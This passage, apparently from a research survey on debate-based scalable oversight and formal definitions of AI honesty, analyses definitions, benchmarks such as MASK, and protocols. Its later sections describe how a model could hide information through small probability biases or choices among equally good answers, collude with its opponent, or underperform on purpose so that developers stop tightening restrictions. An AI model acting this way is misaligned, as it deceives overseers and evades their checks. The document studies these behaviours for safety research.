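Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol can get past the sensitivity limit. Their Bob uses no knowledge of the subject, although a real Bob could probably answer many of the same questions as Alice. Barnes hopes for a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which part would contain a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol would let a mathematician defend a long proof but still exclude the false argument that 10,403 is prime. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, or that researchers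 might replace the black box with a more informative model of human judgement. Like Irving, they doubt that arithmetisation could be adapted to human judgement.

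## Defining honesty so that it is weaker than correctness

In their proof of Theorem 6.2, the equilibrium result for prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Alice dishonest whenever her answer A(x) differs from the right answer L(x). This definition depends only on whether the answer is correct, regardless of any intent to deceive, so a doctor who names the most likely illness is dishonest if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

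This does little harm within the theorem, which assumes that Alice has a strategy for getting almost everything right, so she can avoid nearly all errors. When no such strategy exists, the theorem guarantees her nothing for being as accurate as she can, and it no longer shows how often she is right.

Under the heading "Provably Correct vs Provably Honest", AISI says that developers won't know in advance whether debate can settle a given question, and that where no perfect answer exists, "the debate could output anything". AISI's intuition is that honesty is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A definition that captured this might let a theorem guarantee the model's best guess rather than a correct answer.

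### AISI's tentative definition

AISI's first attempt is a single sentence. A model is honest if no small A-circuit is more than O(ε) better than chance at distinguishing the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones. The parts are as follows:

- M(x) is a run of the model on question x, and the run is correct if it ends with the answer L(x). (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use M for the program that checks a proof, but the sentence only defines a model's honesty if M is the model.)
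- C(x) is a circuit that receives the question and labels the model's answer "right" or "wrong".
- Because an A-circuit can call Alice's strategies, it could, for example, put the same question to the model ten times, ask for a second derivation and compare the results. AISI does not set a limit for "small".
- O(ε) means at most some fixed multiple of ε.

Under this definition, a mistake is honest if the model would not have found it with modest extra effort, using the abilities it already has. The definition doesn't refer to beliefs or intentions, so nobody has to look for them inside the network.

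AISI gives no worked cases, so the examples and tests below are not AISI's. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a much larger pool and gets 300 wrong. In the first scenario, the model is honest because no small A-circuit can find any pattern in the errors. If such a circuit labels 300 answers "wrong", it catches about 90 of the errors and mislabels about 210 of the 700 right answers, which is 30% of each group.

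In the second scenario, a circuit that makes the model redo each question step by step catches 290 of the errors (97%) and mislabels only 7 of the right answers (1%). The model could have found nearly all of its mistakes, so it is dishonest.

The pool has to be large because the strategies available to Alice may include every model of a certain size, whether or not anyone has trained it. For any fixed list of 1,000 questions, one of those models stores all the right answers, and a circuit that called it would detect every error. Some model also contains the factors of RSA-2048, although nobody knows which one. The definition therefore makes sense for a model's behaviour over more questions than any circuit could memorise, but not for a single answer.

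### What counts as chance

AISI does not define "chance", and whether correctness implies honesty depends on it.

The definition fails if chance means 50% accuracy over all runs. A circuit that labels every answer "right" scores 70% in both scenarios, so the model counts as dishonest in both. A model that answers all 1,000 questions correctly is even further from counting as honest, because the same circuit scores 100%.

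A second option is to compare how often the circuit flags wrong answers with how often it flags right ones, as in the two scenarios. A perfect model then passes because it has no wrong answers to compare. But a model that gets 995 of 1,000 answers right fails if some circuit can pick out the five wrong ones, so being almost always correct is not enough for honesty.

This version also penalises a model for being more accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose it is right 85% of the time on 500 questions about established drugs and 55% of the time on 500 about new ones, and no available check can improve any of these guesses. If a circuit flags every answer about a new drug, it flags 225 of the 300 errors (75%) but only 275 of the 700 right answers (39%). The model would therefore count as dishonest under this definition, even though it gave its best guess every time.

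The third option is the best score a circuit could get by giving every answer the same label, which is 70% when 700 answers are right. In the first scenario, no circuit can beat this score. In the second, the circuit correctly labels 693 right answers and 290 wrong ones, scoring 98.3%, so the model counts as dishonest. The circuit that flags new drugs labels only 650 answers correctly, or 65%, so the model that knows less about new drugs passes.

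With this third meaning, correctness does imply honesty. If a model is wrong on a share γ of the questions, with γ below one half, labelling everything "right" scores 1 − γ, and no circuit can beat that by more than γ. A model that satisfies the conclusion of Theorem 6.2 has γ below 5ε and is therefore honest to within 5ε. However, a model can lie on that same small share of questions and still meet this definition of honesty.

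### A model that is always wrong

Suppose a model knows the answer to every question and always gives the opposite. There are no correct runs to compare with the incorrect ones, so a circuit that labels every run "wrong" scores 100%, and no circuit can do better. Although the model lies every time, it passes under both the second and third meanings of chance.

One repair is to compare a circuit's answers with the model's instead of testing whether the circuit can detect the model's errors. A model is honest if no small A-circuit's rate of correct answers exceeds the model's by more than O(ε). The lying model is not honest under this definition, because a circuit that reverses its answers gets them all right. The verdicts on the other two scenarios don't change. In the first, no small A-circuit gets more than 700 answers right, and in the second, reversing the 297 flagged answers raises the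 number of right answers to 983.

For yes-or-no questions, the repair is a small change. Any circuit that labels the model's answers "right" or "wrong" can also answer the questions, by keeping the answers it labels "right" and reversing the others. Each resulting answer is correct exactly when the label was correct, so the circuit is as accurate at answering as it is at labeling. Conversely, a circuit with better answers than the model's can label each of the model's answers by checking whether it agrees. The repaired definition therefore sets "chance" at the score of someone who always trusts the model. It differs from the third meaning only for models that are wrong more than half the time.

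When a question has many possible answers, finding an error no longer supplies the right one. Suppose someone asks the model for the factors of a 600-digit number and it makes up two numbers. Multiplying them reveals the mistake, so the model is dishonest under AISI's definition if it gets some of the other questions right. But if no small A-circuit can find the real factors, none can give a better answer, so the repaired definition does not count the made-up answer as dishonest. To avoid this, the model would have to be allowed to reply "I don't know", and the definition would have to rank that reply above a wrong answer.

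Careless models count as dishonest under both definitions. If a model believes everything it says but makes arithmetic slips that a second pass would catch, most people would call it sloppy rather than dishonest. The stricter classification is defensible for AISI's purpose, since a guess that the model could easily have improved was not its best one. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a model skipped a check out of carelessness or because it preferred the wrong answer. However, whether a slip counts as dishonest depends heavily on the meaning of "small". A slip that takes ten calls to find is dishonest under a limit of twenty calls but not under a limit of five.

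Elsewhere in the same agenda, AISI suggests that accidental mistakes do less damage than intentional ones and asks for a formal account of the difference. A circuit that finds both kinds equally easily cannot be the basis for that account.

### Reporting a probability

A model that replies "yes" when it is 70% sure leaves out its uncertainty, which the user would want to know. If the model may report probabilities, honesty could mean outcome indistinguishability, which is close to the standard that Bob's estimates must meet in prover-estimator debate.

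*Outcome Indistinguishability* gives an example in which passing every efficient test is weaker than being correct. Half of all individuals are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient observer can tell which half anyone belongs to. The correct probabilities are all 0 or 1. Reporting 1/2 for everyone still passes every efficient test, and no feasible computation can do better.

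The strictness of the standard depends on what the tests may look at. *Outcome Indistinguishability* illustrates this with a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. There are four levels of access:

1. The board sees patients' files together with outcomes, which are either real or drawn from the program's predictions.
2. It also sees the program's prediction for each of these patients.
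3. It may ask the program about any other patient.
4. It may read the program's code.

The difference between the first two levels matters for honesty. Suppose no efficient test can distinguish the patients' outcomes from those of patients who each have a 70% chance of survival. The program reports 90% for half of them and 50% for the rest, using a rule that the tests can't reproduce. Its average report is 70%, so the board finds nothing wrong at the first level. At the second level, the board notices that only 70% of the patients given a 90% prediction survive.

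Passing at the second level is closely related to multi-calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases to which she gives a 70% chance of "yes", about 70% turn out to be "yes". She is multi-calibrated if this also holds within each of a stated collection of groups, such as women over sixty.

At the first two levels, some predictor of size at most proportional to s/ε² passes every test of size s to within ε. If ε is 10%, this is about 100 times the size of a test, ignoring constant factors. At the third level, the known construction produces a far larger predictor. If each test makes ten queries, the same rough calculation gives a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. Under plausible assumptions, no construction at the third or fourth level can keep the predictor's size polynomial in both the size of the tests and 1/ε.

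In these constructions the honest predictor is bigger than the tests it has to pass. Under AISI's definition the tests can use far more computation than the model, because a small A-circuit can call the model many times. If a hundred times as much computation always gives noticeably better answers, no model of the given size is honest under the repaired definition. But this can't hold at every size. Either always answering yes or always answering no is right at least half the time, so as models grow a hundredfold at each step, the best achievable accuracy can rise by more than one percentage point at most 49 times. An honest model therefore exists at some size, but that size may be more than a developer can afford.

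AISI considers outcome indistinguishability for a related purpose. Some proposals for overseeing AI rely on Bayesian reasoning, in which a system updates its probabilities as evidence comes in. Calculating these probabilities exactly can take exponential time, so AISI suggests requiring only that the system's outputs be outcome-indistinguishable from the exact probabilities.

A standard for acceptable reports doesn't give anyone a reason to produce them. A strictly proper scoring rule supplies that incentive, provided somebody eventually observes the outcome. For its honesty problem, AISI also points readers to a 2024 work by Neyman, probably *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, whose bibliography includes research on proper scoring rules and on combining forecasts.

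### Saying what one believes

In everyday speech, people are honest if they say what they believe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a definition. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, which assigns probabilities to facts about the world given what the agent has observed. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

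P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations),

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model. The answer is truthful if Y really equals y. Friedl and colleagues note that truthfulness may be too much to ask of an agent that doesn't know everything, whereas honesty is always attainable.

They illustrate the difference with two football referees. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes. The other believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, although they are always right, and rules against their accurate report. Both referees are honest but wrong. The repaired version of AISI's definition would distinguish between them, at least if each behaved this way all season. The first referee could not have done better with the information he had, but a small circuit that followed the linesmen would outperform the second.

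A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. If an agent's observations are enough to settle the answer, and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always right. As the agent's capability grows, its model of the world approaches the true one, so it eventually gives the right answer a probability above one half, which makes that answer its best guess. The theorem does not help with AISI's problem, which concerns questions that the available evidence does not settle.

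Belief-based honesty permits sincere mistakes, but it is not the weaker notion AISI is looking for, because a correct answer can be dishonest. A con man who accidentally tells the truth, for example, says something he believes to be false. AISI's intuition that honesty is necessary for correctness is therefore wrong if honesty means saying what one believes. It holds only for definitions based on what the model could have worked out.

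Best guesses also depend on the wording of the question. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability that a bridge is sound, 35% that its foundations are weak and 25% that its cables are weak. If someone asks what condition the bridge is in, the honest answer is "sound", the likeliest of the three. If someone asks whether the bridge is sound, the honest answer is "no", because the model gives a 60% probability that it isn't. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question may instead ask for a probability or an expected value, and that the definition of honesty would then have to change.

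The main difficulty in training is that nobody can reliably observe a model's beliefs, so nobody can directly reward it for stating them. Rewarding true answers works if the evaluator is infallible, because the model's best strategy is then to give the answer it believes is most likely to be true. Real evaluators make mistakes, and Friedl and colleagues prove that this matters even if none of the mistakes occur during training. Suppose a model learns to judge computer programs from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. It may have learned to report whether a program works or to predict what the engineer would say. These behaviours differ only when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, so a training method that doesn't favour one over the other may produce either.

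### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Researchers have nevertheless tried to measure belief-based honesty in existing models. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that the listener accept it. A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. Each of their 1,500 test cases concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and goes through three steps:

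1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact.
2. It answers the question three times without any such pressure. If the fact has only two possible values, it also answers two indirect questions, to check that its belief is consistent.
3. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

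Ren and colleagues do not count evasive replies as lies, nor cases where the neutral answers are inconsistent, which they record as "no belief". The automated procedure agreed with their hand labels on 86.4% of 150 cases.

The 30 models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores do not describe current systems. Among the ten best-known models, the share of lies ranged from 27% to 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but not to be more honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that models can become more accurate without becoming more honest, so a developer who measures only correct answers may see improvement while the model lies just as often.

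The benchmark treats what a model says when not under pressure as its belief, so a model that told the same lie in every setting would count as honest but misinformed. The method also works better for firm beliefs than for guesses. If a model says "yes" 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, its three neutral answers all agree only 37% of the time. When they disagree, the benchmark may find no belief to compare with the model's answer under pressure.

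*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach for software engineers. It defines an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's judgement at the time, in a setting where the model is supposed to communicate faithfully. The definition excludes omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence, so a model that is 80% sure but claims to be certain has no honesty bug.

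*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states the general limit of such approaches, which is that honesty is "operationally undefined" if researchers can't find out what a model takes to be true. AISI's definition avoids this problem, but applying it requires knowing the right answers. Where these are known, a tester can prove a model dishonest by presenting a circuit that does better. To show that a model is honest, the tester would have to rule out every small circuit, and on the hardest questions no right answers are known to test against.

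### Six models under six definitions

The definitions disagree most clearly about models that answer the same kind of yes-or-no question in different ways:

- The best guesser is right 70% of the time, is equally unsure each time and reports a probability of 70%. No small A-circuit can improve on its answers.
- The bluffer gives the same answers as the best guesser but claims to be certain.
- The careless model is also right 70% of the time and believes its answers, but a quick check would reveal most of its errors.
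- The reverser knows every answer and always gives the opposite.
- The unlucky liar is misinformed about everything and always says the opposite of what it believes, so all its answers are true.
- The pressured liar knows every answer but gives the opposite whenever a prompt gives it a reason to, which happens in 30% of cases.

In the table, "AISI" uses the third meaning of chance, and "repaired" is the version that compares answers. "Indistinguishable" means that the reported probabilities pass tests by small A-circuits with access to them. For this definition, the careless model is assumed to report 70% and the last three models to report certainty. None of the sources applies its definition to all these cases, so the verdicts are inferred from the definitions.

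| Model | Theorem 6.2 | AISI | Repaired | Indistinguishable | Belief | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesser | dishonest | honest | honest | honest | honest | honest or no belief |
| Bluffer | dishonest | honest | honest | dishonest | honest | honest or no belief |
| Careless model | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | honest | honest |
| Reverser | dishonest | honest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | honest |
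| Unlucky liar | honest | honest | honest | honest | dishonest | honest |
| Pressured liar | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest |

Indistinguishability fits AISI's purpose best. It accepts the best guesser, rejects the bluffer and the reverser, and doesn't require access to beliefs. It is wrong about the unlucky liar by ordinary standards, but this doesn't harm a judge who needs a good answer today. It could harm someone who kept using the model after its information improved. The definition is harsh on the careless model, but a debate that tolerated avoidable errors could not guarantee a best guess.

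### What a weaker definition might relax

AISI hopes that a weaker goal would also need weaker assumptions about stability and computing power. The strongest assumption is A-provability, which requires a single strategy that answers every subclaim correctly. A theorem about best guesses would instead compare Alice with the most accurate strategy available to her.

Part of such a theorem already exists. Let a be the share of questions that Alice answers correctly at equilibrium, and a\* the share for the most accurate available strategy. The soundness half of Theorem 6.1 limits Alice's payoff to about a, plus small margins, in units of 1/ρ^(d+1). If the most accurate strategy could secure a payoff of at least a\* − 2ε, the subtraction in the proof of Theorem 6.2 would give a > a\* − 5ε. For example, if the most accurate strategy were right 90% of the time and ε were 1%, Alice would have to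 be right more than 85% of the time.

The argument lacks a guarantee for the most accurate strategy. Completeness in Theorem 6.1 does not provide one, because Alice can't reliably expose Bob's errors when she is unsure of some subclaims.

Stability could be easier to relax for some kinds of argument. It protects Alice against a Bob who places small errors where they do the most damage, while accidental errors are more likely to be scattered. Suppose that 66 out of 99 papers support a claim, and each of the 66 has a 5% chance of being misjudged. If the errors are independent, the chance that they overturn the majority is less than one in a million. If an opponent coordinates the errors so that 17 papers are misjudged at a time, the chance is about 19%. A protocol that only had to handle accidental errors could therefore accept much closer votes.

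The same relaxation would do little for a long proof in which every step has to be right, because coordinating the errors only slightly raises the chance that at least one occurs. If each of 300 steps has a 0.1% chance of error, the proof fails 26% of the time when errors are independent and 30% of the time when they are coordinated in the worst way.

Several protocols from 2026 keep correctness as their goal, including the single-prover proofs of Chen and colleagues and the protocol in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), which uses the verifier's control over the AI model's execution. The rewinding paper makes the same objection as Chen and colleagues, that debate needs a truthful model, and adds that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any model.

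Li and colleagues likewise require Alice to be both honest and correct, but their lower bound suggests when a weaker goal might require less work. The proof of that bound changes the right answer by reversing a few human verdicts that the checker never queries. If neither Alice nor any small A-circuit can predict those reversals, her answer is wrong but still her best guess. A checker that only had to establish that Alice gave her best guess might need fewer queries, and the lower-bound argument would not rule that out. If Alice could predict the reversed verdicts, she would be concealing what she knew, and the checker would again have to find them.

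## What a guarantee of honest answers does not cover

A debate may establish that Alice gave the right answer, or at least her best guess, without restricting how she argued for it. She can choose which true facts to mention, or which of several good answers to give, to serve some other aim. The verdict also can't be more reliable than the human judgements it is based on.

### Choosing among true statements

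Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, and all her evidence is true, but she picks evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked about the cause, and Bob can't win by objecting, because the bridge is unsafe. Holland and colleagues use this example in a framework they call strategic interactive oversight, which treats a debate as both a check on a claim and a way for Alice to influence the verifier.

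In this framework, Alice has two objectives. The task objective, Φ, measures what the debate is supposed to reward, here whether she wins. The latent objective, Ψ, measures some other effect of the conversation, such as what the verifier learns about maintenance. A strategy is task-admissible if its expected Φ is at least some threshold γ. Task-admissible latent optimisation means choosing, among these strategies, one that maximises the expected value of Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight Alice gives to Ψ. She can do this without breaking a rule or causing a wrong verdict, as long as she has several ways of winning that differ in Ψ.

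The paper's simplest case is a search, which can also be illustrated with cracked bolts. A bridge has 300 cracked bolts in one half and 100 in the other, and an inspector has to name a cracked bolt. If he tests bolts at random until he finds a cracked one, it will be in the worse half 75% of the time, so even an unbiased report gives some information about where the damage is. He can also signal something unrelated by choosing which half to favour in his search, while still naming only cracked bolts.

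Holland and colleagues' main results concern doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states the probability of each step's result and small errors go unpunished. Suppose Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the damage came from neglect and subtracts Δ if it didn't. The shared random number turns each stated probability into a recorded "yes" or "no", so the record tends to contain slightly more yeses if the cause was neglect.

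If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is the protocol's measure of precision, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to stop the debate. Alice's chance of winning then stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the full procedure says yes. Meanwhile, the record reveals an amount of information about Q that is at least proportional to

h · min(1, Δ²T),

where T is the number of rounds and h is the verifier's initial uncertainty about Q, measured in bits. Twice as many rounds give twice as much information, and twice the bias gives four times as much, until little uncertainty remains. (The paper's discussion has Δ instead of Δ², but its theorem and proof have the square.) The result assumes that every step is uncertain, with a true probability between 1% and 99%.

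In the most favourable case in the earlier table, with d = 150, this bias is at most 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Suppose that each step has a true probability of one half and that an observer who knows this tries to guess Q by counting the yes answers. The guess is right about 53% of the time after 10,000 rounds, 80% after a million, and more than 99% after ten million. An observer therefore learns very little about Q this way from a debate of ordinary length.

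The probabilities Alice states reveal far more than the recorded answers. If she bases an estimate on R samples, it is a multiple of 1/R, and adding or subtracting Δ shifts it onto one of two grids of numbers. Holland and colleagues prove that, unless 2RΔ is a whole number, someone who knows R and Δ can determine Q completely from a single stated probability. In their model, the verifier sees a stated probability only if Bob stops the debate, but an auditor with the full exchange would see one in every round.

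As a partial remedy, Bob can challenge the last W rounds together. Random errors in Alice's estimates tend to cancel over many rounds, while a constant bias adds up. The verifier collects human answers for all W rounds and rules against Alice if her average error is at least 1/(4d√W). An unbiased Alice still wins at least three fifths of the time when she is right, but an Alice whose bias is 1/(d√W) or more wins at most one time in 150.

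Catching a bias of 1/2,400 takes a window of 256 rounds. If the step in each round is a human judgement, the verifier needs about 44 million answers per round, or 11 billion in total, compared with 20 million for an ordinary dispute. The check also catches only a bias that keeps the same direction. If Alice adds QΔ in odd rounds and subtracts it in even rounds, her errors cancel over the 256 rounds, and an observer who knows the pattern can read Q as easily as before. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and does not make transcripts confidential.

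The theorems show that accurate reports can still contain a hidden signal, but that signal is a single fact hidden in tiny numerical errors. None of the theorems covers how far Alice could shape a person's beliefs by choosing what to emphasise, which is probably a more important question.

Debate does not require Alice to tell the whole truth, as a witness swears to do. If she had to mention all the important evidence, Bob could win by naming something important that she left out, and a person could judge whether it mattered. This requirement would suit debate because Bob could point to a single omission, just as he can point to a faulty step in a computation. To prove that such a protocol works, theorists would need a rule for what counts as important and a Bob who can find the omissions. The protocol still wouldn't cover the order in which Alice presents her evidence or the numerical bias,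 because neither involves an omission.

A rule against any intent to mislead would cover more, but it is harder to define. It can't require that the transcript reveal nothing about Q, because even the inspector who tests bolts at random reveals something about the damage. A workable definition might compare Alice with a neutral prover and require that no efficient test, even one that knows Q, can tell their transcripts apart. It would also have to specify how a neutral prover chooses its evidence, which is easy for a random search but hard for an argument about a bridge.

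Cryptography has a stricter standard called zero knowledge, which requires the interaction to reveal nothing beyond the validity of the claim (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*). Zero knowledge protects the secrets of a prover that follows its program, but it does not stop a prover that wants to reveal something. In Schnorr's protocol with small numbers, for example, the prover is supposed to pick r at random from eleven values. If it picks r deliberately, it still passes every check, and its first message can carry any of eleven signals.

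*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) defines an unambiguous interactive proof as one that prescribes every message the prover sends. A prover that departs from these messages will probably be rejected, even if its claim is true. The protocol also prescribes what to send when the claim is false, and the verifier rejects those messages. The basic version of doubly-efficient debate comes close to this standard if every question has one fixed answer, because Bob can win by naming any entry that Alice has changed. Alice has some freedom if people disagree about the answers or if she has to supply a plan of her own.

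### Choosing among equally good answers

Many tasks have no single right answer that a protocol could enforce. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice may be sound, yet the model may consistently avoid mentioning problems the researchers have overlooked. The paper calls this the exploitable search problem. When many answers earn a similar reward, a model can choose among them to pursue an aim across many questions, even if no single answer does serious harm.

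A model with a hidden aim may be maximising a second, secret reward, or it may be using its choices among equally good plans to send information. If each question has 16 equally good plans, one choice can carry four bits, and 100 choices can carry 400 bits, enough for a 50-character message. Preventing the model from sending information this way would also make it hard for the model to pursue a secret reward.

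A model that chose at random among the good answers would solve the problem, but this is hard to enforce. If developers rewarded randomness, a model that writes code could vary its variable names and still make the same harmful choices. Theorists often force a random choice with a hash function, which assigns each solution a string of k bits that looks random. If only solutions whose string is all zeros count, the model has to search through about 2ᵏ solutions to find one. Pfau and Irving expect that k might have to be in the thousands, because a long program leaves so many details open, and no efficient algorithm can search that many solutions. AISI adds that a model could reword its preferred solution until its hash was all zeros.

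Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil" and the rest acceptable.
2. Alice gives an answer without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule accepts her answer, she wins.
4. If it rejects her answer, Bob wins only if he can produce an acceptable answer that scores about as well.

Suppose there are four equally good plans, and Bob's best rule accepts only one. If Alice chooses each plan with equal probability, she wins a quarter of the time whichever one he accepts. If she chooses her favourite 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, he can accept one of the others, so she wins only 10% of the time. Bob can therefore make her randomise without knowing her secret aim.

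To conclude anything about safety, Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score. For example, a harmful flaw could be removed from a program without affecting the rest. Under this assumption, Alice gives a good answer at least half the time if she has unlimited computing power. This is a weak guarantee for any single answer, but it could still stop a plot that requires many coordinated choices. If a plot needs a flawed plan in each of 20 projects, and each plan independently has a 1/2 chance of being flawed, the plot succeeds about once in a million attempts.

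A critic in the comments on the post objects that the game could make a well-behaved Alice worse, because some of Bob's rules may reject every harmless answer, and Alice would then have to give harmful answers some of the time to avoid being predictable. Someone replies that harmful answers should be only a small share of high-scoring answers, so an Alice who is always good would already be close to the equilibrium. This is plausible for research plans if most flaws also make a plan visibly worse. It is less convincing for code, where a security hole may not affect the score at all. The person replying also concedes that the game probably can't keep all such flaws rare.

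With unlimited computing power, the game also has the same solution as rewarding randomness. Pfau and Irving hope to gain an advantage by restricting Bob to rules that a short prompt can describe, since no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables. They don't know whether the game still works when the players have limited computing power or limited data. If Alice and Bob share a hidden aim, they might collude by avoiding the strategies that training is supposed to reinforce. One test Pfau and Irving would find persuasive is to train a model to write vulnerable code, train it further on the game, and see whether its rate of vulnerabilities returns to normal.

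A duty to tell the whole truth would cover the case of the research adviser. The critic notes that advice which mentions an overlooked problem is better than advice which doesn't, so comparing answers side by side would favour the advice that mentions it, if people can recognise the problem once someone points it out. The duty would not help when the plans are equally good and the model leaves nothing out.

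For those cases, a definition of honesty would have to require that the model's choice not depend on any side aim. AISI lists as an open problem whether one can prove that a system makes no "use" of its freedom in this sense. A single answer can't prove it, because a fair random choice could have produced any of the good answers. The proof would have to cover the model's choices over many questions or the procedure that generates them. A model may also deliberately underperform, which matters for methods like hashing. If developers tighten the restriction until the score drops, a model can cause them to stop too soon by letting its score drop early.

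### When the judge is wrong

Zhang and colleagues point out that the guarantees for debate, and Chen and colleagues' guarantees for single provers, define correct answers by human judgement. Suppose 80% of readers think that a clause lets tenants keep pets, but a court would rule that it doesn't. If the agreed procedure follows the majority, the correct answer, L(x), is yes. A model that correctly applies the law and answers no is then wrong by definition and loses the debate to one that repeats the misreading. Asking more people removes random noise but not a mistake that most of them share.

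Requiring Alice to be sincere would make her say no, but the protocol would still penalize her for it. A proof that debate rewards sincerity here needs either a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on these readers or an assumption about how often they are wrong. Irving asks separately whether the full procedure would be safe if someone carried it out without any of debate's shortcuts, and whether training for debate yields the same result. Systematic human bias can make the full procedure unsafe, regardless of whether training reproduces its result.

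*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that the human-judgement oracle H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a probability distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose a rule that rejects up to a fraction ε of questions, and he can replace the person's answer with his own whenever the debate reaches a rejected question. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors within this limit. In the debate about pets, she could no longer win by relying on the misread clause if Bob's rule rejected questions about it.

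What the guarantee covers depends on which questions μ describes. If μ describes the questions people ordinarily answer, and they get 1% of those wrong, trained debaters may learn to ask almost exclusively about that 1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation would concentrate their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If μ instead describes the questions that trained debaters ask, developers can observe it, but evidence about people's accuracy on ordinary questions may not apply.

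A commenter on Irving's post raises the opposite problem, that Bob may have too much power. With a million possible questions and ε = 1%, he can overrule 10,000 answers. The debate about nine medical trials had only 81 judgements at the bottom, so if he chooses his rule after seeing the main question, he could overrule all of them and defeat every argument, sound or not.

Bob's rule also has to cover every possible question, which makes it far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, near the start and ask Cliff whether Bob may overrule each answer. The verifier resets Cliff after every question and tests him on random questions from μ to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff then has to identify unreliable judgements before the debate reaches them, which Irving thinks could be very hard. AISI also asks whether the estimator in prover-estimator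 debate could block questions that exploit human bias.

It is unclear how to choose ε, the allowance for human error, when the correct answers are unknown. Replies to the post suggest comparing quick judgements with those of expert teams that take longer, or raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. The second method measures how much error the system can tolerate, which may be less than people actually make.

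The first method depends on extra effort making people more accurate, which it doesn't always do. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), freelancers researched GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and translation. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. The study did not test debates of several turns, and GPT-4 is an old model, but the result is a reason not to take agreement after careful research as proof of accuracy.

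Debate can correct some mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, with about half the participants starting from a false general belief. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser with an assigned side produced no improvement. Even after the debate, these judges were wrong 42% of the time, so a theorem that allows for an error rate of at most 1% would not apply to questions like these.

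Groups did somewhat better, reaching 65.3% when Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven brought no significant improvement. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of seven copies of one model. This fits the idea that a vote can't correct an error all the voters share. Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others, who found that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

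A weak judge is easier to compensate for than a biased one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge supplied the training signal, and letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism partly made up for weakening that judge. A model trained with the weakened judge and a reply gave answers nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no reply, although the weakened judge was still less reliable. But an extra reply can also give a debater another chance to exploit a judge's bias.

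Zhang and colleagues give each claim a fixed truth value that doesn't depend on human judgement, and they allow the person checking it to make mistakes. One of their examples tests whether two large matrices have been multiplied correctly. The checker multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product with probability at least 1/2. If she carries out each test incorrectly with probability at most 2%, whatever happened in earlier tests, a wrong product passes all five tests with probability below 4%, and a correct one passes them with probability at least 90%.

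More tests would catch more wrong products, but they would also give the checker more chances to reject a right one. If she misunderstands the test in a way that always hides the error, the 2% limit fails and she may pass a wrong product every time. Each application therefore has to justify its own limit on human error, much as Irving's protocol needs a value for ε. The model also covers only statements with a definite truth value, so it can't be applied to whether a contract is fair, which may have no correct answer apart from people's judgment.

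## Honesty guarantees in trained models

In a theorem, an honest prover is a strategy that someone can write down or at least prove to exist. Training moves a neural network towards such a strategy, but the network will sometimes depart from it. How far completeness and soundness still hold depends on whether only the prover learns or the verifier learns too.

### A learned prover and a fixed verifier

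If people write the verifier by hand, soundness still holds for any network that training might produce, because it covers every possible prover. Completeness is harder to guarantee because it concerns one particular prover, which a network can only approximate. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, point out that classical proof systems don't guarantee that an "almost honest" prover can convince the verifier.

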